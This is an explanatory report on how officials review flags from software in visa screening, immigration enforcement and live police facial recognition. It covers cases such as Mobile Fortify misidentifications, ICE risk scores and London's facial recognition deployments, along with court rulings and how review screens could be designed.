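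For most other hits, the official assesses the risk and decides. The risk indicators can combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The regulation forbids a national unit to decide automatically on the basis of a hit against these indicators and requires an individual assessment. This is sensible, but a short form gives the official little to assess. If the nurse was flagged for fitting a pattern, rereading their occupation and home town will only confirm that they fit it. The official needs new facts, such as a work contract or an explanation of the trip.

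The national unit normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application, so by 9 a.m. on Friday. If it asks for documents, the nurse has ten days to send them and the unit then has another 96 hours. In exceptional cases it can call the nurse to an interview, after which it must decide within 48 hours. These deadlines protect applicants from open-ended delay, but they also mean that an official with a full queue on Thursday night may be tempted to refuse the application rather than ask for more information.

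A refusal must state the grounds, name the national unit that decided and explain how to appeal. The appeal takes place in that unit's country and under its law. The nurse might therefore need a Polish lawyer to contest a refusal that prevented a holiday in Portugal. Applying again may be easier, and under the regulation an earlier refusal must not automatically lead to a second one.

### Sorting visa applications in Britain and Canada

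ETIAS will clear most travellers without review by an official. A visa system may send every application to an officer but still vary how closely the officer reads it. The British "streaming" tool, withdrawn in 2020, did this by rating applications green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned that streaming could become a decision-making tool in practice.

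The campaigners who challenged the tool also objected that its past results could influence its later ratings. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and that 100 in each group use a false document. A full check finds 80% of the false documents and a quick one finds 30%. If the tool rates the first country red and the second green, and officers give red applications the full check and green ones the quick check, they will refuse 80 people from the first country and 30 from the second. Anyone who then uses refusal rates to update the ratings will conclude that the first country's applicants are more than twice as risky, although both groups used false documents at the same rate.

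Canada's immigration department began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended the system to applications from other countries in 2022. The software identifies routine applications using rules that draw on officers' past decisions. It can determine that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, such as having enough money and a reason to return home, but an officer still checks for criminal or security problems before issuing the visa. Officers assess the remaining applications in full, and the software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

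This is a better design than a red label because it doesn't present the officer with an accusation, but scrutiny is still unequal. An applicant in the routine group skips the eligibility assessment, which would uncover most weaknesses, such as an unexplained bank deposit. Another applicant with the same deposit might have to explain it because people with similar profiles got fewer visas in the past. Officers who know that the software has already removed the easy files may also read the rest more suspiciously, even without a label.

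Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the Canadian department also introduced in 2018, influences attention differently. It displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet, where officers can work through the applications and generate notes, including standard reasons for refusal. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions.

That answers the charge that a machine refuses people, but not the concern about what officers read. A spreadsheet can fit an applicant's age, funds and travel history more easily than a two-page letter explaining why a 45-year-old accountant wants to study again. The officer can open the full file, but must choose to do so for each row, and using a ready-made sentence about doubtful reasons for study takes less effort than answering the letter.

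Canadian courts have focused on the result. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court found that an officer, not Chinook, had refused a permit, and held that the decision had to be reasonable, whatever software had helped to assemble it. This approach is fair to a careful officer who uses a spreadsheet, but it makes judges depend heavily on the written record, and the department did not keep the working spreadsheets. A judge could see the notes that officers had copied into the case file, but not what had been on the screen.

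### Speed and unequal scrutiny

Authorities defend sorting mainly on grounds of speed. They argue that someone with a steady job and ten earlier visits should not have to wait behind an applicant whose employer must be phoned, and that officers can spend the time saved on the harder case. They add that only officers refuse people. Software may also be more consistent. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* (Rinaldi and Teo, 2025) acknowledges that AI can treat like cases alike at a scale and speed that people cannot match.

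Critics reply that requiring an officer to sign every refusal does not help much if officers search only some groups' files for grounds to refuse. An officer with half an hour can find a small inconsistency in almost any file. Rinaldi and Teo warn of bias against minorities and of outputs that the people affected can't understand or contest. They also fear that border technology will entrench a two-tier system in which migrants have weaker rights than citizens.

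The authorities are right that reading every file equally closely would waste time, but that doesn't justify a stricter standard of proof for applicants whom software has rated as risky. The critics' objection also applies to automatic approval, which looks harmless because nobody complains about it. If software clears nearly everyone from one country and hardly anyone from another, the system can be unfair even if every refusal has a good reason.

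An authority can reduce the problem without losing the time that flagging saves. It can hide the risk rating until the officer has read the application and recorded an initial view. It can also apply the same standard of proof to every file and add some randomly chosen unflagged files to the officers' queue. If officers find faults as often in those files as in flagged ones, then flagged files have shown more faults only because officers checked them more closely.

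### Before confirming a flag

A reviewer should start with the reason for the flag rather than its colour or score. The reviewer also needs everything the traveller has supplied, including anything in the traveller's favour. The next steps depend on the kind of flag.

| Flag | What the reviewer should see | What to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name matches a watchlist | The watchlist entry and the traveller's passport details | Date of birth, document number, and whether the alert is still valid | Which details matched and which did not |
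| A journey fits preset criteria | Each criterion that matched, and the whole booking | Innocent explanations, and whether the facts support a reasonable suspicion | The facts behind the suspicion, and those against it |
| Software has rated a visa application high-risk | The full application first, then the rating and its reasons | Whether the same evidence would satisfy an officer in a low-risk file | The document or gap that decided the case |

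In each case, the reviewer should ask whether they would take the same step if a colleague had handed them the file without a flag. If not, they need to get more evidence or decide in the traveller's favour. They should also be able to send the traveller a question, because databases and bookings don't record why someone bought a one-way ticket.

The reviewer should record enough for a second person to repeat the review. A note such as "Risk criteria met, refer to police" only repeats the flag. A useful note might read: "Paid in cash the day before travel. Card on the return booking belongs to a suspect in an open trafficking case. No family link found. Refer." If the second note is wrong, a supervisor or judge can see where the mistake is.

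If the flag came from another country, the note should name that country. In a 2020 judgment on visas, the Court of Justice held that an applicant refused because another member state objected must be told which state objected and the specific ground for refusal. The officer who signs the refusal may be unable to correct the other country's record, but the applicant will at least know which country to ask.

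## Reviewing identity matches and risk scores in immigration enforcement

A visa officer can usually ask an applicant for another document and wait for it, but an immigration officer who stops someone in the street has only a few minutes and a phone to identify them. Someone else, usually at a desk, then decides whether to detain the person, supervise them or pursue their case. Software contributes to both the identification and this later decision. An agency should review the two separately, because a correct identification doesn't show that the person needs to be detained, and a fair detention policy is little help to someone officers have misidentified.

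### How Mobile Fortify identifies people

Agents of ICE and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used the face-matching app Mobile Fortify since May 2025. According to *Mobile Fortify*, the app's entry in DHS's January 2026 list of its AI systems, the phone captures an image of a face, fingerprints (without contact) or an identity document and sends it to CBP. CBP's systems compare it with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details. ICE only displays the results and did not train, test or evaluate the matching software.

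Under a February 2025 privacy document, as summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the agent photographs the person for a face search and can take fingerprints if the search finds no match. People can't decline. The department keeps the images for 15 years, regardless of citizenship and even if they match nothing.

Fingerprints are better evidence than a face match, but agents turn to them when the face search has failed. A wrong face match needs a fingerprint check just as much as a failed search does. An agency could require that check before officers detain anyone based on a face match. This wouldn't settle every case, because some people have no fingerprints on file and a phone may take a poor image of a fingerprint.

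The number of wrong matches also depends on how many photographs are searched. User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* refer to a bank of 200 million images, while Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the number of face images in the underlying government databases at more than 1.2 billion. If the software wrongly paired two strangers only once in ten million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would still produce about 20 wrong candidates on average, and the person in front of the officer might not be in the database.

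According to the manuals, a match shows the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. An agent may therefore read "ordered deported" while still deciding whether the two faces belong to the same person. It would be safer to show the photograph first, and the immigration history only after the agent has recorded a conclusion about identity.

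In January, eight months after agents started using the app, ICE had yet to finish the impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process. ICE wrote in its entry that testing, independent review and monitoring were also in progress, and that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment. Anyone assessing the app now should start from the list that DHS revised in July, then ask CBP for the test results and ICE for the appeal procedure.

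### Two names for one woman

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, watched a man get into a white van. They ran the number plate, concluded that the registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that an officer then photographed one of the people they detained, a woman called M-J-M-A- in court papers. The app, Mobile Fortify, returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned someone else.

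ICE's facial recognition app returned two different names for the same woman. Both were wrong, according to testimony by a CBP official in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The officers should have realized from the conflicting names that they had not identified her. ICE still moved her to a detention facility in Washington state that day, and released her within days, after she had gone to court.

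The app also failed to find one of the other workers. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes footage in which an agent says "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him". A failed search is not evidence that someone is in the country unlawfully, because the databases may also lack a usable photograph of a citizen. The officer's record should include failed and conflicting searches, or a supervisor who reads it later will see only the search that produced a name.

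The officers had come to Woodburn partly because of another app, the address-finding tool ELITE. It displays a map of people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so the map can include people who have since become citizens. One witness said its leads were generally "not accurate". Officers called one apartment complex "target rich" and sent number plates from there to a colleague to look up. A reviewer who checked only the face match would not have seen how weak the officers' reasons for being there were.

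### A match against a birth certificate

According to 404 Media, ICE has told lawmakers that a Mobile Fortify result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. One reason to give biometrics weight is that a birth certificate has no photograph, so it is easier to borrow or forge than a face.

But a face match can't definitively establish a person's status. It may lead to the wrong person's record, as it did twice in Woodburn. It may also lead to the right person's record but an out-of-date entry, such as a visa overstay from years before the person became a citizen. Fingerprints would expose the first mistake, but finding the second takes a search of citizenship records. If a match conflicts with a birth certificate, the officer should resolve the conflict before detaining anyone on the basis of the match.

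The app can also clear people. Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen, was walking home from a Chicago gym when agents pulled over and questioned him. 404 Media's *How a US Citizen Was Scanned With ICE's Facial Recognition Tech* reports that they let him go only after scanning his face, although he had told them he was a citizen. Supporters could credit the scan with ending the stop, but a citizen whom the software failed to recognise might have waited much longer.

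DHS defended its handling of the data in a statement to the *Washington Post*, quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, citing "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention. The statement does not address whether a match is right or what an officer should do when other evidence contradicts it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of WIRED's reporting, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS approved the app after removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. That suggests the 2023 directive against acting on a match alone no longer restrains these officers. A coalition led by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) called the use of the app in the field reckless and asked DHS to end it.

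### Face scanning by local police

Under 287(g) agreements, local police carry out some immigration duties for ICE. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app for them, Mobile Identify. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. This merges the two reviews. If the instruction is all the officer sees, they can't compare the photographs, question the record or judge whether detention makes sense.

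A second app, the ICE Task Force Module, is probably a version of Mobile Fortify. A DHS privacy document dates its launch to September 2025, and Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some forces had it by June. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could eventually receive it. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the app would draw police into "immigration decisions that they are untrained for". It is unclear how ICE would train these officers, or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

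An agency that shares a face search with other forces could let their officers submit the photograph and have a trained examiner interpret the result. The person would have to wait longer by the road, but an officer without experience of immigration records would have difficulty noticing that one is out of date.

### What the courts have decided

The woman arrested in Woodburn became the lead plaintiff in a class action. US immigration law lets officers make a civil arrest without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before officers can get one. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon had a practice of making such arrests without assessing escape risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that in February 2026 he barred warrantless civil immigration arrests in the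 state unless the arresting officer first makes an individual finding that the person is likely to escape. ICE must also document its warrantless arrests and report on them every 30 days.

The government's lawyers argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director had already solved the problem by telling agents to assess and document escape risk. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents were doing in practice. In June he certified two classes of arrested people, and ICE has appealed both the injunction and the certification, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*.

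The injunction does not prohibit face scanning, but it requires officers to judge for themselves whether someone will run. A face match cannot settle that, since even knowing a person's correct name is little help in predicting it. The judge also noted that nothing short of fingerprints would have made the officers certain who the woman was.

Illinois and Chicago challenged the scanning more directly, in a suit against several policies that included a "Biometric Scanning Policy" (Illinois Attorney General, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit but said she did not condone the administration's actions and left the state room to sue again, Raw Story reported on 1 December (*Judge turns Trump court victory on its head*, 2026). In a separate police case in Kentucky, a judge ruled in November that an uncorroborated face match cannot justify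 an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

### The Risk Classification Assessment

ICE officers use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to keep someone in custody until their hearing. The officer enters information from records and an interview, such as criminal history, missed hearings, family, home, work and any serious illness. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and recommends what to do. The officer can disagree, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

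At first the tool could recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor. In 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release.

Figures from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against ICE's New York office, cover the periods before and after the change. Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people it had assessed as low-risk. Between June 2017 and September 2019, it released about 3%.

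The software was not the only cause. The new administration had ordered more detention in January 2017, and New York's officers might have followed that policy whatever the software recommended. In 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the office had probably adopted a policy of refusing release to almost everyone, and ordered it to make individual decisions. Still, removing the software's option to recommend release made such a policy easier to carry out. An officer who released someone could no longer point to the tool's recommendation if the person later disappeared, and would have had to defend the decision alone.

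A 2024 report by the DHS inspector general found that in fiscal year 2023, ICE released 3% of the people whom the tool had recommended detaining. This figure is separate from the 3% reported for New York. An article published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026) treats it as evidence of blind reliance on the software. The number alone can't establish that, since the law requires detention in some cases and the tool may have been right in others.

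More damagingly, the inspector general also found that ICE had carried out no assessment for 33% of the people it detained in 2023 and 43% in 2022, and that its officers often couldn't explain how the tool had reached a rating. If someone missed a hearing because the court sent the notice to an old address, an officer can't discount the missed hearing without knowing that it raised the rating.

### The Hurricane Score

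ICE also supervises people outside detention while their cases continue. From February 2019 it used a machine learning tool, the Hurricane Score, to predict who would abscond. The tool rated each person's risk from one (lowest) to five (highest), based on patterns in earlier cases. Officers used the rating, along with other factors, to decide how closely to supervise each person.

AILA's article objects that ICE never disclosed the score's inputs or their weights, and that the score did not account for a person's circumstances, including the kind of protection they were seeking. A high score could also damage the person's asylum case if it led to detention, where it is harder to find a lawyer and gather evidence. The article argues that ICE should not use such tools in asylum and similar cases at all.

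According to the article, defenders of risk scores say that officers are inconsistent too, and that a common score reduces the differences between field offices. This is a fair argument against leaving the decision to officers alone, but consistency helps only if the score measures the right thing. A tool that overrates the risk of one nationality will do so in every office. Officers are unlikely to discover this mistake, because nobody learns whether a person they detained would have turned up for the hearing.

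FedScoop reported that ICE had retired the score by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended".

### Accepting and rejecting recommendations in Britain

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case or action a caseworker should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments after a year-long freedom of information dispute. According to the *Guardian*'s November 2024 account of the documents, caseworkers who accepted a recommendation clicked a button and confirmed that they had updated the other systems, while those who rejected one had to tick boxes giving their reasons and write an explanation.

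The Home Office responded that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. It declined to comment when asked whether the screen favoured acceptance.

The first part of that answer addresses fears of an opaque, self-learning system, but rejecting a recommendation takes the same effort whether rules or machine learning produced it. The second part describes what caseworkers should do, but the screen makes doing it slow. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day, of which 12 are wrong. If accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and rejecting one takes five minutes, rejecting all 12 takes an hour and accepting them takes two minutes, a difference that matters to a caseworker with a daily target.

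Asking caseworkers why they rejected a recommendation can help developers find faults and lets managers check that caseworkers aren't avoiding difficult files. But when a caseworker accepts a recommendation without explanation, managers have no sign that the caseworker read the file. The Home Office also did not specifically tell people that IPIC was processing their cases, so the people best placed to spot a mistake had no reason to look for one.

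### Designing the review

The designer first has to decide which outcomes the screen offers and what happens if nobody chooses one. A detention screen should list every outcome the law allows, with none preselected. If no officer chooses one before the deadline, the case could go to a named supervisor with a short time limit. Detaining the person automatically would punish them for the agency's delay, and releasing them automatically could free someone dangerous. The choice is easier for a tool like IPIC, because a recommendation to start enforcement can wait until an officer reads it.

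Accepting a recommendation should also take about as much effort as rejecting it. For either answer, the reviewer could write one sentence naming the fact that decided the case and the document it came from. If each reason took a minute to write, the 48 correct recommendations in the IPIC example would add 48 minutes a day, so the agency would need more staff or fewer cases per person. A menu of ready-made reasons would be quicker, but reviewers would soon learn which one to click. For low-stakes decisions, such as whether to order a paper file, the agency could stop requiring reasons for both answers.

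Reviewers need to see the evidence against a recommendation as easily as the evidence for it. For a face match, this means the other candidates, any failed or conflicting searches, and the documents the person has shown. For a risk score, it means facts such as a fixed address, a sick child or a record of attending every hearing. The screen should also let the reviewer correct facts and add documents, since the most important evidence may be a letter the person is carrying.

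An agency must decide which cases a second person reviews. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends detaining 20 people, and the first officer spots 12 of the mistakes. If only departures from the tool need approval, the supervisor sees those 12 cases and can only do harm, by reversing correct releases. The other eight people stay in detention without a second review. If a second reviewer also checks detentions and spots half of the remaining mistakes, four more people are released. An agency with too few staff to review every detention could start with cases where the evidence conflicts and add a random sample of the rest.

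The second reviewer should have no arrest target. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A supervisor responsible for reaching that number has a reason to approve a doubtful match.

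## Reviewing live alerts from cameras

Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. Officers approach only people whose faces trigger an alert, whereas an immigration agent with a face-matching app scans someone the agent has already stopped. The officers have to compare the camera image with the watchlist image before the person walks away.

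Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The largest user is London's Metropolitan Police (the Met).

### From the watchlist to the stop

The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the Met's September 2024 policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. An officer applies in writing to use the cameras at a particular place, and an authorising officer must refuse if the plan is disproportionate. Police may use the cameras in crime or missing person hotspots, to protect events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that someone they want will appear. Staff then load a watchlist, which averaged 15,537 entries between September 2024 and May 2025.

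The software converts each passing face into numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the list. It raises an alert if a score exceeds a threshold, which the Met increased from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

| Step | Who can stop the process | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and watchlist | The authorising officer | Until the cameras go on |
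| Alert | Nobody; the threshold decides | Under a second |
| Comparing the two images | A trained engagement officer, helped by the system's operator | About 10 seconds |
| Approaching the person | The engagement officer | About 10 seconds |
| Questions | The officer, by letting the person go | Minutes |
| Arrest, search or detention | The officer, who needs grounds beyond the alert | Minutes, unless there is danger |

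The times are illustrative and assume that officers stand 30 metres beyond the camera and the person walks at 1.4 metres per second. That leaves about 21 seconds for both the comparison and the approach. Checks under the EU's two-person rule would have to fit into the same 21 seconds. A commander can suspend or end the deployment at any time, for instance if low sun starts causing bad matches.

Under the policy, officers must consider whether the lighting, the system or the person's appearance could have caused the alert. They must not approach someone automatically because of an alert, but they should generally speak to the person once they have assessed the match. An alert alone is not enough for an arrest, search or detention, so officers should first make further enquiries. They may act sooner if the person doesn't comply and they honestly believe they have to, but they must then check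 as soon as they reasonably can. This exception could easily apply to an innocent person who is angry at being stopped.

The Metropolitan Police expected to publish updated documents by March 2026, so anyone applying these rules should check for a newer version.

### Why accurate software can raise mostly false alerts

Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, so it raises 8 true alerts and about 10 false ones. More than half its alerts are wrong, even though it correctly ignores 99.99% of the people who are not on the watchlist. This happens because so few of the people checked are wanted, as with airline passenger screening.

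If an operator rejects nine in ten of the false alerts and none of the true ones, officers approach 8 wanted people and 1 person who isn't wanted. If a hurried operator also rejects 2 true alerts, officers approach only 6 wanted people and 1 who isn't, and the two people whose alerts were wrongly rejected walk past. If only one person in the crowd of 100,000 were wanted, the same software and the first operator would produce an average of 0.8 correct approaches for each mistaken one.

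Longer watchlists produce more false alerts, just as huge databases do for ICE's face-matching app. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 people on it, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. An authority that adds doubtful names therefore gives its reviewers more mistakes to catch.

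### What police forces have recorded

Recent deployments have done much better than this example. According to POST, the Met's cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026 in which cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. Essex Police reported that one of the 61 alerts in its early deployments was incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

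| Deployment | Faces scanned per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,000 | 56% |
| London, January to early September 2024 | 33,435 | 2.1% |
| London, 2024–25 | About 330,000 | 0.5% |
| Essex, October 2023 to early 2025 | 383,356 | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | About 153,000 | 3.1% |

The Australian force publishes an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This is a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert. An officer reviewing an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about one in 32.

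The real deployments also found wanted people at a higher rate than in the example. London had roughly one true alert for every 1,600 faces, compared with one for every 12,500 in the example. The rate depends heavily on the place. At the Perth Royal Show, the Australian cameras raised alerts at about a third of the trial's average rate, so the same number of false alerts would have made up a larger share of the total there.

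South Wales Police has reported no false alerts for several years and says the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest there, according to Computer Weekly. These results are encouraging, but they come from the forces themselves. Officers can't confirm an alert if the person disappears into a station before they establish who it was. A force should therefore report unresolved alerts separately instead of counting them as correct.

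A correct alert doesn't necessarily justify an arrest. The Australian officers identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, more than the 122 people they arrested. In London, fewer than half of the true alerts led to an arrest. Police put some people on a watchlist to check whether they are obeying a court order, and an officer who has confirmed the person's face still has to find out whether the person is obeying it.

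### False alerts and mistaken stops

A false alert by the software becomes a mistaken stop only if an officer accepts it and stops the person, so the two need separate counts. Holgate and Farbey record 12 false alerts in London between 1 January and 10 October 2025. The police had no contact with the person in four of these cases, which means they had contact in the other eight.

Human review therefore prevented at most a third of the mistaken approaches, far fewer than the nine in ten in the example. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the eight may have been short, polite conversations. The remaining false alerts may also have been unusually difficult, since the higher threshold had already removed weaker resemblances. The policy could also explain the result, because if officers generally expect to approach anyone whose match looks plausible, they will settle many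 doubts by asking the person.

Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, near London Bridge on 23 February 2024 after facial recognition software matched him with a brother who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man, but still questioned him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest when he refused. They let him go after checking the brother's police record and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos, according to *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, a statement by Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that backed his case.

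Relatives who look alike are hard to tell apart from two photographs, so the comparison before the stop could reasonably have failed. The questioning is harder to defend, because once officers doubted the match, they could have looked up the brother's record straight away and told Thompson what would settle the matter. When officers approach someone to check a software match, that person shouldn't have to disprove it.

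Police can also stop someone by mistake after an alert identifies the right person, for example if a court withdrew the warrant that morning and nobody updated the watchlist. Comparing the faces would not reveal this, so officers also need to check that the reason for the listing still applies.

The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* shows a better way to publish results. Its table for the port of Holyhead counts alerts and interventions separately, for both correct and incorrect matches. The cameras scanned about 10,000 faces on the listed dates in November and February. They raised two alerts, both correct, and officers intervened both times. Two February entries also show an intervention with no alert. The table doesn't explain these entries, but the separate columns let readers notice them and ask why.

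### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Reviewers can reject a false alert and still fail to prevent a police stop. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Allen had put an empty crisp packet in a pocket, and an AI system that searches the school's camera footage for guns flagged the packet as a possible weapon.

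Omnilert, the company that supplies the system, told the BBC that its staff looked at the image, judged that it resembled a gun and sent it to the school district's safety team. The principal's letter to families describes what happened next. The district's security department reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who did not realise it had been cancelled, then reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found nothing.

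One human review wrongly confirmed the alert, another correctly rejected it, and the rejection did not reach the person who called the police. Omnilert said its system had operated as designed. That may be true of the detection software, but the overall process had no effective way to recall an alert.

A principal who believes there is a gun at school understandably calls for help without waiting, so a safer arrangement would not rely on the principal to check for updates. The cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, by the same route and with the same prominence, and each recipient should have to acknowledge it. Anyone who passes an alert to the police should say whether a reviewer has confirmed it, and the dispatcher should be able to check the alert's current status before officers arrive.

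The same failure could happen with face matches if an officer starts walking towards someone while a colleague elsewhere is still comparing the images. It becomes more likely as police separate the cameras from the staff who watch them. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture and monitored them remotely, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests. The Met planned to use such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. If a remote operator rejects a match, the officer on the street has to hear about it within seconds.

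### What *Bridges* and *Thompson* decided

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had objected to being scanned. The Court found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone, and the rules had no criteria for choosing locations.

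The human check did not fix these defects, because it takes place after somebody has chosen the list and the location. It also did not satisfy South Wales Police's legal duty to consider equality. The force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. A lower court had been reassured by the rule that two people, including a police officer, had to agree on a match before anyone acted. The Court of Appeal accepted that this might be an important safeguard, but said that the duty concerned the process the force had to follow and that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces.

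Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Met's rewritten policy, arguing that it still gave officers too much choice about where to use the cameras. On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on purpose, watchlists and locations, together with the requirement that each deployment be proportionate, prevented arbitrary decisions.

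The judgment does not establish that the police treated Thompson lawfully. He was stopped under the previous policy, and the Met had already paid to settle that part of his claim. The claimants did not argue that the current policy was disproportionate, and the judges declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. Thompson is seeking to appeal.

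A police force that relies on the judgment should have rules as specific as the Met's, and should not treat the judgment as approval of every stop made under those rules. The judgment is also little evidence of how well officers compare faces, because nobody asked the judges to assess that.

### What the regulator's audits cover

In August 2026 the ICO reported on five of the police forces it had audited and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO found live facial recognition more compliant than retrospective searches.

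An earlier audit of South Wales and Gwent police found that trained staff oversaw their facial recognition technology and that no decisions were solely automated. According to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*, the audit examined training, data retention and impact assessments, and did not focus on the technology itself. An audit like this can confirm that a force has trained reviewers and given them a procedure, but it can't show how many false alerts they reject.

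The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported in March that Essex Police had paused its use of live facial recognition over the risk of inaccuracy and bias. In one evaluation of the Essex software, detection rates ranged from 94% for Black men on the watchlist to 86% for white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The evaluators found no statistically significant effect of ethnicity or gender. If the difference in detection rates were real, wanted Black men would be more likely to face arrest than wanted white men, even if every alert were correct.

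Western Australia's information commissioner had no formal role in preparing the state's trial, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*, and warned that police might gradually extend the technology to new purposes. The police are now evaluating the trial internally. They have not published how many of the 9 incorrect alerts led officers to stop someone, and an outside regulator should ask for that figure first.

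### The people who raise no alert

Most people who pass a facial recognition camera are scanned without anyone reviewing the result. Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces scanned in London in 2025 at 4.2 million. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) says that the technology "is not automated decision making", because officers always decide what to do with a suggested match. That is a reasonable description of a stop if officers really assess the match, but the scan happens without an officer making any decision about the individual.

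Some people on the watchlist pass the cameras without raising an alert. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software had an 89% chance of finding someone on the list, so it would miss about 11 in every 100. Officers watching the screen cannot spot the people it misses, because the Met's system blurs every face that hasn't raised an alert.

For people whose faces are not matched, the lack of human review is meant to protect privacy. The system immediately deletes the numerical template of an unmatched face, though the Met can keep the camera footage for up to 31 days. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal called automatic deletion without human observation crucial. It considered the effect on an unmatched passer-by negligible, and said the effect did not become weightier because many other people were affected in the same way. Having an officer check every face would make the scan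 more intrusive.

Big Brother Watch objects to the scan itself. It argues that using cameras as identity checkpoints treats everyone as a suspect, and that police should use them only in the most serious cases. Supporters can answer that a comparison lasting a fraction of a second does very little harm to an innocent person, and that police have used the same cameras to find a missing 14-year-old at risk of exploitation and people wanted for rape. Weighing these considerations is a political question as well as a legal one, and the government has consulted on a new law.

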